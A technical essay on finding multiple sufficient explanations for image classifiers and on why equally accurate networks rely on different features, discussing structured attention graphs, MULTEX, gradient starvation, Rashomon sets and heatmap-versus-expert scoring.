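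The percentages look like the more reliable of the two. In *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers*, the group reports that about 30% of images have more than one explanation if the sets may share a patch, and the percentages for w = 15 add up to 31%. Results from another group also support the percentages. In *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023) ran the same search on a VGG network with about 3,900 ImageNet images and allowed no overlap. They found a single explanation for 83% of the images, and the mean works out to 1.25 explanations per image. So for this kind of network, roughly one image in six has a second explanation that does not overlap the first.

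In *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022) applied the search to 13 networks and report much higher counts, averaging 6.8 to 12.6 explanations per image. They appear to have counted sets regardless of how much the sets overlapped, which would explain why a VGG network averages 6.9 in their table.

A more useful figure for the birder's complaint than either count would be how much of the image belongs to at least one minimal set. Counting overlapping sets can overstate the number of distinct features, since seven sets may all be versions of the cheek. But suppose the cheek with the eye is enough for the label, and so is the cheek with the wing. The strict count is one because both sets include the cheek, although the wing is a relevant region that the first set leaves out.

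### A graph in place of a heatmap

A dozen overlapping sets are hard for a user to make sense of, so Shitole and colleagues arrange a few in a **structured attention graph**. They first pick three sets that differ as much as possible, each time adding the one whose largest overlap with those already chosen is smallest. These three go at the top of the graph. Below each set are versions of it with one patch removed, then two, and every version is shown with the network's confidence. A branch ends when the confidence falls below 40%.

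For the network that recognises a goldeneye by the eye alone, or by the cheek and wing together, the graph would have those two sets at the top. Below the cheek and wing set, it would show that removing either patch brings the confidence down to 0. A reader could see that either set is enough for the label and that the second needs both of its patches. The Shapley values of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 cannot show this.

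The graphs can also help explain mistakes. VGG labelled a photograph of a seashore "shopping cart" because of a fence along the coast. Its confidence in that label was above 83% with the fence and its reflection in view, and 52% with the fence alone. The reflection wasn't enough on its own, but it contributed to the error.

To test whether the graphs help people, the researchers gave each of 60 engineering students a graph, an I-GOS heatmap or a Grad-CAM heatmap. Each of ten questions showed two versions of a photograph with different parts covered, and the student had to choose the one the classifier would label with higher confidence. The students answered every question before and after seeing the explanation. With graphs they got 8.6 right on average, compared with 5.4 with I-GOS, 5.3 with Grad-CAM and the 5 expected from guessing. The group's later review puts the improvement from the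 graphs at 57% to 86%. Students with heatmaps did slightly worse than with no explanation, though the difference wasn't significant. Students with heatmaps were also as sure of their wrong answers as of their right ones, whereas students with graphs were less sure when they were wrong.

Users took about 70% longer per question with the graphs than with heatmaps. With an earlier version, they spent 140% more time than without an explanation, much of it matching patches in the question to patches in the graph, and did no better. The final version lets users click on an answer to highlight the related parts of the graph. Another 40 students, for a total of 100, tried two reduced versions. Scores fell without the clicking but stayed above those for heatmaps. Scores also fell when users could click but saw only the top sets, so the lower levels of the graph matter too.

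The result is convincing evidence for a narrow claim, that people can predict what a network will do with a partly hidden object from a graph but not from one heatmap. However, the study's design favours the graph. It used images that have several explanations, which most images don't, and it asked about the network's confidence on masked images, which the graph displays. The graph also doesn't name the patches, so a birder would still have to recognise that the third patch in the fourth row is a striped wing.

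### A search without a grid

Chockler and colleagues raise several objections to this method, and their own program, MULTEX, does not use its grid. MULTEX accepts a set of pixels if the network gives those pixels alone the same top label as the whole image. By default, it requires no minimum confidence.

MULTEX first ranks the pixels by their responsibility for the label. A region's responsibility is 1/k, where k is the size of the smallest minimal set that includes the region and changes the label when masked. For network A, that set is the cheek and wing together, so each has a responsibility of 1/2. Masking either one changes network B's label, so there each has a responsibility of 1. Unlike the Shapley value, this score therefore distinguishes a network that needs either region from one that needs both. In the network that needs the eye, or the cheek with the wing, all three regions get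 1/2, so the wing is as bright as the eye instead of a quarter as bright. Responsibility still falls as the number of interchangeable regions grows, and ten of them would get 1/10 each.

The exact calculation is infeasible for real images. MULTEX approximates it by cutting the image into large random pieces, subdividing those that matter and discarding the rest, then repeating the process with other random pieces and combining the results. To find explanations, the program then places a circular "searchlight" at random and shows the network only the pixels inside it. If the network doesn't give the label, the circle grows a few times. If that fails too, the circle returns to its original size and moves towards pixels with higher responsibility. Once the network gives the label, the program trims the circle by starting from a blank image and adding the pixels inside the circle in order of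 responsibility until the network gives the label again. It repeats this from many starting points and keeps the largest collection of explanations that overlap no more than the user allows.

The circle makes explanations in separate pieces harder to find. If a network needs both a mark on the head and another on the flank, for example, its explanation has two pieces. The researchers acknowledge that such cases are difficult for a spatial search, though they report success on one photograph of a partly hidden bus.

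No program can promise a full list. Minimal explanations never contain one another, and a theorem by Sperner limits how many such sets n elements can have:

maximum number of explanations = C(n, ⌊n/2⌋)

An image can have at most as many minimal explanations as there are ways to choose half of its elements, which is about 63 trillion for 49 patches. Chockler and colleagues show that a classifier can reach this limit. If it labels an image "green" whenever at least half of the pixels are green, then any half of the pixels in an all-green image is a minimal explanation.

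Finding a second explanation is as hard as finding the first. For either one, checking that a set yields the label takes one run of the network, but ruling out every smaller set inside it can take exponentially many. The proof that the second is as hard starts with a hypothetical method that quickly decides whether a set is an explanation other than one already known. Using the whole image as the known explanation adds no information, so the method would also solve the original problem quickly. The paper places the problem in a complexity class named DP, while Kelly and Chockler place it in a related one, co-NP, but the difference doesn't matter in practice.

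Running times are short because all these programs compute approximations. In tests by Shitole and colleagues, Grad-CAM took 3 seconds per image and the widest beam search took 28, or 38 including building the graph. MULTEX took about 15 seconds on different hardware.

### What the counts depend on

Chockler and colleagues compared the two programs on about 3,900 ImageNet photographs and three networks: a ResNet50, a ConvNeXt (a newer convolutional network) and a vision transformer. These are the shares of images with more than one explanation, calculated from their counts, with no overlap allowed:

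| Network | Beam search, 90% of confidence | MULTEX, 90% of confidence | MULTEX, top label only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 30% | 48% | 92% |
| ConvNeXt | 28% | 13% | 98% |
| Vision transformer | 10% | 5% | 31% |

The paper's main text claims that MULTEX consistently finds more explanations. That is true for ResNet50, but at the same 90% threshold the beam search finds more for the other two networks, whose results are in the appendix. The last column matters more, because it shows that the share of images with several explanations depends on how confident the network has to be. For ConvNeXt, that share rises from 13% to 98% when the program no longer requires a minimum confidence.

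Some objections to the beam search are fair. It needs a heatmap from inside the network, which the owner of a commercial model may not provide. Its fixed grid can also cut a field mark in half. MULTEX's explanations are smaller, covering about 8% of the image, compared with 14% for the beam search.

Two other objections to the earlier method are weaker. The first is that it returns thousands of explanations for a single image, for which Chockler and colleagues cite Jiang and colleagues. But the thousands in that paper are fragments of explanations that keep at least half of the original confidence, and the paper counts them separately from full explanations. The second is that the method may accept a set for which the network ranks a different label first. This can't happen if the network's confidence on the full image is above 0.56, because 90% of that is more than 0.5 and no other label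 can be higher. In the ResNet50 test on ImageNet, the original label ranked first in 94% of cases. The figure fell to 2% when Chockler and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.01, but at that threshold a set no longer has to keep most of the original confidence, which is what made the sets convincing.

MULTEX's default has the opposite problem, since it would accept the washbasin's sufficient set with its confidence of 0.04. For the birder, a set should both keep the label ranked first and keep most of the confidence, and MULTEX can require both.

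ResNet50 labelled a photograph of a tennis player "racket", and MULTEX found three separate explanations. Two contained part of the racket and had confidences of about 0.23. The third contained part of the player's shorts and had a confidence of 0.25. A program that stopped after one explanation could have shown only a piece of the racket and given the user no reason to suspect a problem. All three confidences are low, so "racket" was the network's top label for the shorts, but a weak one. Searching for more explanations can reveal evidence that no expert would accept, as well as features missing from the first explanation, such as a duck's wing.

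### When more of the image changes the label

Shitole and colleagues call it reasonable to assume that a classifier is monotonic, meaning that showing it more of an image never makes it lose the label. Under that assumption, it is easy to check whether a sufficient set of patches is minimal. If masking any one of the patches is enough to lose the label, no smaller subset is sufficient. Without the assumption, a much smaller subset might be sufficient even though all the sets in between fail, and a set of ten patches has 1,022 smaller non-empty subsets to rule out.

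The assumption failed completely for Kelly and Chockler's ladybug and less severely for their washbasin. The network gave one set of pixels in the washbasin photograph a confidence of 0.757, higher than the 0.6 it gave the whole photograph. Other pixels brought the confidence back down to 0.6, even though the network also labelled them "washbasin" when given them alone.

Testing whether a set of ten patches keeps the label whatever else is visible would take about 550 billion runs of the network, one for each combination of the other 39 patches. Running it on a random sample of those combinations would at least let us estimate how often the label changes.

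The complete explanation can catch a redundant region with less computation. Kelly and Chockler find it in one pass, copying pixels into a blank image in order of responsibility while deleting them from the original. They stop when the network assigns the label to the first image, with as much confidence as the user requires, and no longer assigns it to the second. For network A, a program that started with the cheek would have to continue until it reached the wing. The pass takes about 6 seconds per image on a ResNet50 and 16 on Swin, a vision transformer. The result can still miss a relevant region, as in the three-region example.

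They also define a **1-complete explanation**, which must reproduce the original confidence as well, in practice to four decimal places. For the washbasin, it covered 82% of the image, too much to serve as a list of distinguishing features.

The label the network gives the rest of the image can be more informative than the set itself. With the complete explanation removed, the network labeled the ladybug a "leaf beetle" and the washbasin a "toilet seat". In a photograph of a colobus monkey, the set lay around the muzzle, and the network labeled the rest of the picture "guenon", another kind of monkey. Kelly and Chockler conclude that the network relied on the muzzle to distinguish the two. Field guides use features in a similar way to separate similar species, but this result shows only what this network uses, not whether a primatologist would choose the muzzle.

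### Sufficient sets that mean nothing to people

The sets so far have mostly been pieces of a picture that a person could recognise, but a search over single pixels can find sets that a person could not. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, started from whole CIFAR-10 images and repeatedly masked the pixel whose removal reduced the model's confidence least. They stopped when 5% of the pixels remained, which is about 51 scattered pixels in a 32 by 32 image. Three kinds of convolutional network, trained on whole images, classified these pixels almost as accurately as the full pictures (92.5% to 94.8%, against 92.5% to 95.2%). Their average confidence rose slightly, which is more evidence against monotonicity.

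Four people tried to classify 100 of these images and got 19% right, compared with the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. Carter and colleagues call it "overinterpretation" when a network finds strong evidence for a class where people see nothing relevant.

They argue that the dots are real patterns in the data rather than a quirk of the trained networks. New networks that they trained only on such dots reached 92.5% to 95.0% accuracy, compared with 50% to 54% for dots chosen at random. This test is weaker than it looks because the dots were chosen to support the first network's own answer, in the test images as well as the training images. The choice of pixels may therefore reveal the answer, and a new network can learn from it even if no network relies on those dots in a complete image. Consistent with this, another network of the same design, trained on whole images, got only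 26% right on the first one's dots.

For ImageNet, a faster version of the method masks many pixels at a time. An Inception v3 network trained and tested on 10% of each image's pixels reached 71.4% accuracy, against about 77% for one that uses full images. Some of the sufficient pixel sets are easier to interpret here, and more worrying. The pixels for a pizza lay on the edge of the plate and the table, and those for a traffic light lay in the sky.

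These results are a reason to search for missing field marks in patches rather than pixels. A patch is coarse, but it is large enough to contain a cheek or a wing bar, and an expert can say whether it does. Jiang and colleagues give a technical reason for the same choice, which is that low resolution makes it harder for the search to exploit tiny changes that fool the network.

The networks in Carter and colleagues' study are now old, and at least one of its findings does not seem to hold in later work. Carter and colleagues found that misclassified images had smaller sufficient sets than correctly classified ones, and took this as a sign that relying on a few odd pixels leads to errors. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, compared minimal sufficient sets across a range of architectures, including ConvNeXt and EVA, a more recent family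 of vision models, and found that misclassified images had larger sets. The two studies used different networks and different search methods, and either difference could explain the opposite results. Until the cause is known, an unusually small or large explanation is not a dependable warning that the label is wrong.

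## Why equally accurate networks rely on different features

A search for further sufficient sets can only find features that the network uses. Network C in the duck example ignores the wing, so even an exhaustive search would not show a birder the wing's stripes. Yet C's training photographs may have shown the wing as often as the cheek. A network can learn to use only some of the informative features in its training photographs, and two networks trained on the same photographs can learn to use different ones.

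### How one feature crowds out another

Networks learn by gradient descent. A loss function measures the error on each labelled image, and the training program repeatedly changes every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. With two labels, the usual loss for one image is

L = log(1 + e^(−m))

The margin m is the score of the correct label minus the score of the other one. A margin of 0 corresponds to a confidence of 0.5, and a margin of 4.6 to 0.99. How hard an image pushes on the weights depends on the slope of the loss, whose size is

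p = 1/(1 + e^m)

The value p is also the probability that the network still gives to the wrong label, and it is 0.5 when m = 0. If the cheek alone raises the margin m to 4.6, p falls to about 0.01, one fiftieth of its starting value. The push to learn the wing is proportional to p, so it shrinks by the same factor even if the network has learned nothing about wings.

A small model shows how much less a network learns about the wing when the cheek is also visible. Suppose the margin is m = 3a + b, where a and b are the weights on the cheek and the wing. Both weights start at 0, and the cheek's signal is three times as strong as the wing's. Gradient descent raises a at the rate 3p and b at the rate p, so the cheek always supplies nine tenths of the margin. When the confidence reaches 0.99, the cheek contributes 4.14 and the wing 0.46, and the wing alone would give a confidence of only 0.61.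 After the same training time on photographs that showed only the wing, the wing would contribute 2.2 and give a confidence of 0.90. With the cheek visible, the wing's contribution would take nearly 40 million times as long to reach 2.2.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name "gradient starvation" for a related case, in which a common feature slows the learning of a rarer one. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki and colleagues, 2020) defines one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. The small duck model behaves this way. Engineers often add a penalty on large weights, (λ/2)(a² + b²), to the loss, and training then ends where b = p/λ. A stronger cheek signal increases the margin and lowers p, so b is also smaller.

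Pezeshki and colleagues prove the effect for two labels and two features of unequal strength whose learning is coupled, in a network so wide that its output is almost linear in its weights. Their "features" are mathematical directions in the network's derivatives, which need not match anything visible. They also demonstrate the effect with points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the two classes, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly to open a narrow gap between the classes, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard ways of preventing overfitting did not restore the curved boundary. They note that starvation can also help, because a network that does not use weak features cannot overfit to them. This benefit depends on the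 dominant feature being as reliable in new images as in the training images.

A network can also rely on a feature because that feature is simple. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah and colleagues (2020) built artificial datasets in which the label depended on several features of different complexity. They measured a feature's complexity by the number of straight pieces a classifier needs to separate the classes using that feature alone. They then scrambled some of the features across examples and measured the AUC, the chance that a random example of one class scores higher than a random example of the other. Scrambling the simplest feature reduced the AUC to 0.5, the level of random guessing, while scrambling all the complex ones left it at 1.0. Fully connected, convolutional and sequential networks all behaved this way, as network C did, and adding more complex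 features made no difference.

Researchers are less certain how far this extends to photographs. Morwani, Batra and colleagues explain in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial data because "feature" has no general, rigorous definition. Their definition and proofs cover networks with one hidden layer. Nobody can yet calculate whether a round cheek patch is simpler than a striped wing, so the theory can't predict which of the two a duck classifier would rely on.

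The differences between networks are also hard to explain on either account. If the cheek is a stronger or simpler feature than the wing, every training run should produce a network that relies on it more, including all eleven of Pazzani and colleagues' goldeneye networks. Something that varies between runs must play a part.

### How the random seed can decide

In *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) trained ten ResNet-34 networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred categories. The networks differed only in their random seed, and all of them fitted the training images almost perfectly. Their test accuracy averaged 71.7%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, so none of the runs had gone wrong. Averaging the ten networks' outputs raised accuracy to 76.9%, which could not have happened if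 they had all made the same mistakes.

Their explanation assumes what they call **multi-view** data. Each class has several features, any one of which is enough to recognise it. Most images show all of them, but some show only one. Take two features, and let µ be the share of images that show only one of them. For the common goldeneye, µ might be 0.2, with a tenth of the photographs showing only the cheek and another tenth only the wing. Training then proceeds roughly as follows:

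1. The network's filters, which detect small patterns, start with random weights. By chance, one filter responds slightly more to the cheek than any filter does to the wing.
2. Strong responses grow disproportionately faster than weak ones, so the lead widens.
3. Once the cheek gives a large margin, p is close to zero for the nine photographs in ten that show it. Most of the photographs that could teach the wing have stopped pushing.
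4. The last tenth show only the wing. They are too few to teach it, and the network fits them by memorising accidental details.

The second step can turn a negligible difference into a decisive one. If each response grows at a rate equal to its own square, a response that starts at 0.011 will reach 1 when one that started 10% lower, at 0.010, has reached only 0.10, a tenfold difference.

The trained network makes no errors on its training photographs, but the details it memorised do not help with a new photograph that shows only the wing. Such photographs make up half of µ, so the theorem puts the error of a single network between 0.49µ and 0.51µ, or about 10% for these ducks. With other starting weights, the network learns the wing first and fails on photographs that show only the cheek. A large enough ensemble includes networks of both kinds, and its error is at most 0.01µ, or 0.2%.

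The proof relies on strong assumptions. It covers a two-layer convolutional network with a smoothed activation function, trained by gradient descent from random starting weights, and data constructed to have several features per class. The features must also be similar enough in strength for chance to determine which ones the network learns. The result therefore seems compatible with gradient starvation, which predicts that the network would learn a much stronger feature in every run. The seed would matter only when the features are similar in strength.

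Several of Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments support their account. When they trained the sum of ten ResNet-34 networks as one large model, it reached only 68.9%, so the ensemble's advantage does not come from its size. On artificial data without the multi-view structure, ensembles brought no gain, even though the seeds still differed. They also trained new networks to reproduce the ensemble's outputs instead of the plain labels. These networks averaged 73.6%, and an ensemble of them reached 75.6%, no better than the original ensemble. The researchers conclude that each new network had learned most of what the original networks had learned between them. However, all of this evidence is about accuracy, and ensembles would gain just as much if the networks differed in textures that no birder would call a field mark.

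### Learned but barely used

Network C may have learned features that have little effect on its answers. The final layer of a classifier usually computes each label's score as a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. A feature can be present in those outputs but have almost no effect on the score because its weight is close to zero.

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko et al., 2022) provides evidence that a network can encode features it doesn't rely on. A spurious correlation is a coincidence in the training data, such as a lake appearing behind most of the ducks. If retraining only the final layer is enough to stop a network from depending on the lake, the earlier layers must already have carried information about the duck. Shah and colleagues' scrambling test measures which features a network relies on, so it can miss others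 the network has encoded.

If a network encodes the wing but doesn't use it, masking the wing barely changes the output, so masking can't detect that encoding. A more informative test would be to freeze all but the final layer of network C, retrain that layer on photographs with the cheek hidden, and check whether the network can now recognise the duck by its wing. Success would have to be compared with a baseline, because some information about the wing would get through even untrained layers. When Allen-Zhu and Li trained only the final layer of networks whose other layers had random weights, the best of these reached 30% to 42% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%.

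A network that doesn't use the wing may need only a new final layer to start using it, if the earlier layers already encode it. Otherwise, those layers have to change as well.

### The set of equally accurate models

The statistician Leo Breiman introduced the term **Rashomon effect** in 2001 for the existence of many models that fit the same data about equally well but give different accounts of it. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. The Rashomon set is the set of models that are nearly as good as the best one:

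R_ε = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L* + ε }

A model f in the family F counts as equally accurate if its error L(f) is at most L* + ε, where L* is the lowest error in the family and ε is the tolerance. Nobody can compute the full set of such models for neural networks, so researchers train a pool of networks and keep those with low enough error. The networks they find therefore depend on which ones they train and how large a tolerance they allow.

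The set becomes manageable if most of the network stays fixed. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, work with networks that compare parts of an image with learned examples, called prototypes, and then add up the weighted similarities. They freeze everything except these final weights w. Near the best weights w*, the loss is approximately quadratic, so the weights with a loss of at most θ form an ellipsoid:

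(w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*) ≤ 2(θ − ℓ*)

Here ℓ* is the lowest loss, and the matrix H describes how steeply the loss rises in each direction. To remove a prototype, the method looks for points in the ellipsoid where the prototype's weight is zero. If there are none, every model in the set relies on that prototype. Such a prototype is the counterpart of a necessary region, but for a whole dataset and a family of models instead of one image and one network.

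Many prototypes were dispensable. On photographs of birds, cars and dogs, the researchers removed up to 100 randomly chosen prototypes without lowering test accuracy. In one example, removing a prototype roughly doubled the weight of another that looked quite different. They also reduced a skin lesion classifier from 21 prototypes to 12, and its accuracy rose from 70.4% to 71.0%. Another prototype seemed irrelevant to them, but the method identified it as indispensable. When they removed it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9%.

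So networks can encode the same features, weight them differently and still be equally accurate. These results show that such alternatives exist, but not how often ordinary training produces them. To measure that, researchers have to train the same network many times.

### How much explanations change from run to run

Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed, in *Agree to Disagree*, retrained networks with different seeds, orders of training examples and dropout rates. (Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training to prevent overfitting.) They wanted to know whether the explanations stayed the same, and they used a second classifier to find out. For each pair of networks, they explained the same images with both and trained a simple model, logistic regression, to tell which network an explanation came from. If its accuracy is M, the consistency of the pair is

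C = 1 − 2|M − 0.5|

Explanations that the model can't tell apart give M = 0.5 and a consistency of 1. If it always identifies the right network, the consistency is 0. These are some of the averages, with the accuracy that each implies:

| Model | Images | Explanation method | Consistency | Implied accuracy M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | Handwritten digits | SHAP | 0.94 | 0.53 |
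| Ensemble of ten networks | Handwritten digits | SHAP | 0.22 | 0.89 |
| ResNet18 | Handwritten digits | SHAP | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| DenseNet-121 | Chest X-rays | SHAP | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| DenseNet-121 | Chest X-rays | Integrated gradients | 0.17 | 0.92 |

The X-rays came from MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection, and the networks had to detect oedema, a build-up of fluid. In the abstract, networks have a consistency of about 33%, compared with 94% for kernel methods, the family that includes support vector machines. But the 94% comes from handwritten digits, not X-rays. Networks trained on the same digits scored between 0% and 22%, so the gap is even larger when both methods use the same data.

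The support vector machine's consistency of 94% mainly reflects how it is trained. Training is a convex problem, so it has a single best solution, and the order of the examples and the seed hardly affect the result. The consistency does not show that the machine uses more of the evidence, because a machine that ignored every wing would be just as consistent.

Consistency measures whether two networks' maps differ systematically, not how large the difference is or whether a radiologist would care about it. A consistency of 33% therefore doesn't mean that two networks agree on a third of the image. If one network's maps were always very slightly brighter in one corner, logistic regression could identify them every time, and the consistency would be 0 even though the maps looked identical to a person. On three sample X-rays, Watson and colleagues found differences both in the lungs and heart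 and in the background. The X-ray figure for SHAP also comes from only six comparisons, all between networks fine-tuned from an already trained one. The seed could not change most of their starting weights, so these networks don't directly test Allen-Zhu and Li's account.

Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, come closer to such a test. They trained pools of 100 networks that differed only in their starting weights, only in the order of the training examples, only in the random pattern of dropout, or in all three. For images, they used a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. For each pair of networks that gave an image the same label, they used four explanation methods to measure how many of the highest-scoring pixels the two networks' heatmaps shared.

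On tables of numbers, changing the starting weights generally produced the least overlap. On images, the gap between the sources of randomness was much smaller. If starting weights alone decided which features an image network learned, networks with the same starting weights should have had clearly more similar heatmaps. This suggests that the order of the examples and dropout can also affect which features the network learns, although pixel overlap is a crude measure because it counts two heatmaps as disagreeing when they highlight different pixels of the same wing.

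Apicella and colleagues suggest several reasons for the smaller gap, but only as hypotheses, because they used different kinds of network for tables and images. One is that accidental agreement is more likely in a CIFAR-10 image, where the top 10% contains about 307 values, than in a short table, although two random selections of 10% overlap by 10% on average, whatever the number of values. Another is that image networks may learn similar visual features in every run and differ mainly in the final classifier. This would fit the last-layer evidence, but when Watson and colleagues compared the layers of networks trained on digits with different seeds, the final layers were similar and the middle ones differed considerably.

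Equally accurate networks can also give the same image different labels. The CIFAR-10 networks in the 2026 study were about 86% accurate, yet for up to about half of the test images, at least two networks in the Rashomon set gave different labels. An image counts even if only one network out of up to 100 differs from the rest, so most pairs of networks agreed far more often than this suggests. On Fashion-MNIST, the share of images with conflicting labels was typically below 20%.

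In *Rashomon in the Streets*, Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict what a car would do in a street scene from descriptions of the objects around it, such as their distance and direction of movement. They kept 32 graph neural networks, which process objects and the relations between them, and 100 models built from decision trees, all within 5% of the best model of their kind. They ranked more than 40 features by importance for each model and measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 for identical rankings and close to 0 for unrelated ones. It averaged 0.32 for the tree models and 0.07 for the networks, compared with the 0.03 expected from 32 random rankings.

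Agreement between the networks was highest for the single most important feature and fell as more features were included. If the same holds for photographs, retraining a duck classifier might leave the brightest region of its heatmap in place but change the fainter ones, which are most likely to include a missing field mark. This is only a plausible guess, because the street models received a list of named relations rather than pixels.

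### A different network or a different heatmap

In all these comparisons, two heatmaps can differ even if the networks behave alike. SHAP and LIME usually estimate their scores from random samples, so they can give slightly different scores for the same network. Gradient methods avoid this problem, but their maps can still reflect details of a network that do not affect its label. To show that a difference is real, a study has to connect it to how the networks behave.

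Watson and colleagues checked the quality of their explanations by testing whether the scores predicted changes in the output, whether the scores stayed stable when the image changed slightly, and whether another network could recognise the class from the explanation alone. The first two measures correlated only weakly with consistency, at 0.4 and −0.3, and the researchers concluded that the inconsistency comes from the networks. These checks only partly rule out the explanation method as the cause, because explanations can be good on average even if the particular places where two maps differ are noise. The low consistency of integrated gradients is stronger evidence against random sampling as the cause, since integrated gradients doesn't use random sampling.

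Apicella and colleagues found similar trends across all four explanation methods, so their result does not depend on any one method. They caution that low overlap does not prove different mechanisms. The street-scene study leaves testing the sensitivity of the explanation method to future work.

*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb, 2026) checks more directly whether models rely on the different features that SHAP identifies. If SHAP ranks the cheek highest for one model and the wing highest for another, changing the cheek should affect the first model more, and changing the wing should affect the second more. The researchers applied this test to models that predict house prices and wine quality. The top-ranked feature differed in only 10% to 12% of comparisons, and 66% to 76% of those failed the test. About 75% would fail if each condition were a coin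 toss, because a comparison has to meet both. The researchers conclude that differences between explanations are often artefacts of the explanation method.

The result is a serious warning, but it has two limits. First, the accurate models were all built from decision trees and used tables of 8 or 11 features. No neural network came close enough to the best model to qualify. Second, the test changes one feature at a time, which barely affects the output when features are redundant. Even a correct explanation could then fail the test, so some of the failures may come from redundancy rather than noise.

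LIME would have given a different impression, because on the wine data it ranked the same feature first for practically every model and wine, which left almost nothing to test. The researchers leave open whether one feature really dominates or LIME smooths over the differences. An explanation method can therefore hide differences between models when its results are stable, or suggest differences that don't exist when they are unstable.

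Common ways of grading explanations can make this worse. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) object to grading every model's explanation against one fixed answer in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*. If the answer for a common goldeneye is "cheek and wing", a truthful heatmap of network C gets a lower grade because it leaves the wing dark. Heatmaps with higher grades reveal less about which network they came from.

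Their alternative, AXE, tries to predict the model's output from only the features that an explanation ranks highest. It finds the examples in the dataset that are most similar on those features and bases its prediction on the model's outputs for them. The researchers tested it on credit and criminal justice models that used race or gender but were designed to make SHAP or LIME attribute their outputs to a harmless feature. AXE gave the correct explanation the higher score in every comparison, while two measures based on changing the inputs were wrong half the time.

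AXE uses only real examples, which protects it from this kind of deception but creates a problem with redundant features. If every photograph in the dataset shows both the cheek and the wing, the wing predicts network C's answers as well as the cheek does, because each species has its own version of both. An explanation that names the wing would then score as well as one that names the cheek, even though network C never uses the wing. Masking the cheek would reveal the difference, but the filler itself might change the network's answer. Unaltered photographs of ducks with their heads turned away would avoid that risk, if enough were available.

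## How heatmaps compare with the regions experts mark

Studies that compare heatmaps with expert judgement usually don't change the network. Researchers take images on which specialists have outlined the evidence, compute a heatmap for each image and measure how well it matches the outline. A poor match can mean that the heatmap omits a field mark, highlights the wrong place, or highlights the right place along with a large area around it. Only an omission supports the birder's complaint about the dark wing, and the most common scores do not distinguish it from the other two faults.

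### From heatmap to score

A heatmap has a value for every pixel, while an expert's outline only separates inside from outside. Researchers therefore keep only the pixels with values above a threshold. They then usually calculate the intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by the remaining region and the outlined region, divided by the total area the two cover.

Suppose a birder outlines a duck's cheek and wing, and the two regions are equal in area. Three very different heatmaps get the same IoU:

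| Part of the image above the threshold | IoU | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cheek exactly, and nothing else | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Cheek and wing, plus an equal area of water | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Two thirds of each region, plus half as much water | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Recall is the share of the outlined area that the heatmap covers, and precision is the share of the heatmap that lies inside the outline. The cheek-only heatmap misses a feature, which lowers recall. The blurred one that spreads over the water has perfect recall but low precision. The last one is slightly out of place and loses some of each. IoU merges the two numbers:

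1/IoU = 1/precision + 1/recall − 1

Some studies report specificity, the share of the background that the heatmap does not highlight, but it is nearly always high when the features are small. If the cheek and wing fill 2% of the photograph, the blurred heatmap has a specificity of 0.98, even though half of what it highlights is water.

Recall can also be high when a heatmap omits a feature, if that feature is much smaller than the others. If the wing is nine times as large as the cheek, a heatmap that covers only the wing has a recall of 0.9 and an IoU of 0.9. Researchers have to calculate recall for each feature separately to find out whether one is missing.

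The hit rate needs no threshold, because a heatmap scores a hit if its brightest pixel falls inside the expert's outline. This is a fair test of whether a heatmap points to something relevant, but it cannot detect a missing second feature, because a heatmap of the cheek alone scores a hit every time. Pazzani and colleagues also measure the distance from a heatmap's centre of mass to a point that a person has marked. This works for a single feature such as the bill, but with two features it can penalise the better heatmap, because the centre of mass of a heatmap that covers both cheek and wing lies between them.

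The choice of threshold alone can remove a feature. Pazzani and colleagues rescale each heatmap from 0 to 1 and by default keep values above 0.3. In the three-region goldeneye example, where the cheek and wing each have a quarter of the eye's Shapley value, this threshold would keep only the eye, while a threshold of 0.2 would keep all three regions. If the regions are equal in size and a birder outlines all of them, the IoU is 1/3 with the 0.3 threshold and 1 with the 0.2 threshold.

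The shape of the expert's marking also affects the comparison. *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020) compares heatmaps with rectangles drawn around signs of pneumonia. An oval fills about 79% of the smallest upright rectangle around it, so even a perfect map of an oval shadow would have an IoU of only about 0.79.

### Chest X-rays

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven heatmap methods with radiologists on ten findings. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others independently outlined the same findings to provide a human score for comparison. The classifiers were ensembles of 30 networks trained with labels but no outlines. The main comparison covered only X-rays on which the classifier had correctly detected the finding, so that heatmaps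 were not penalised for wrong diagnoses.

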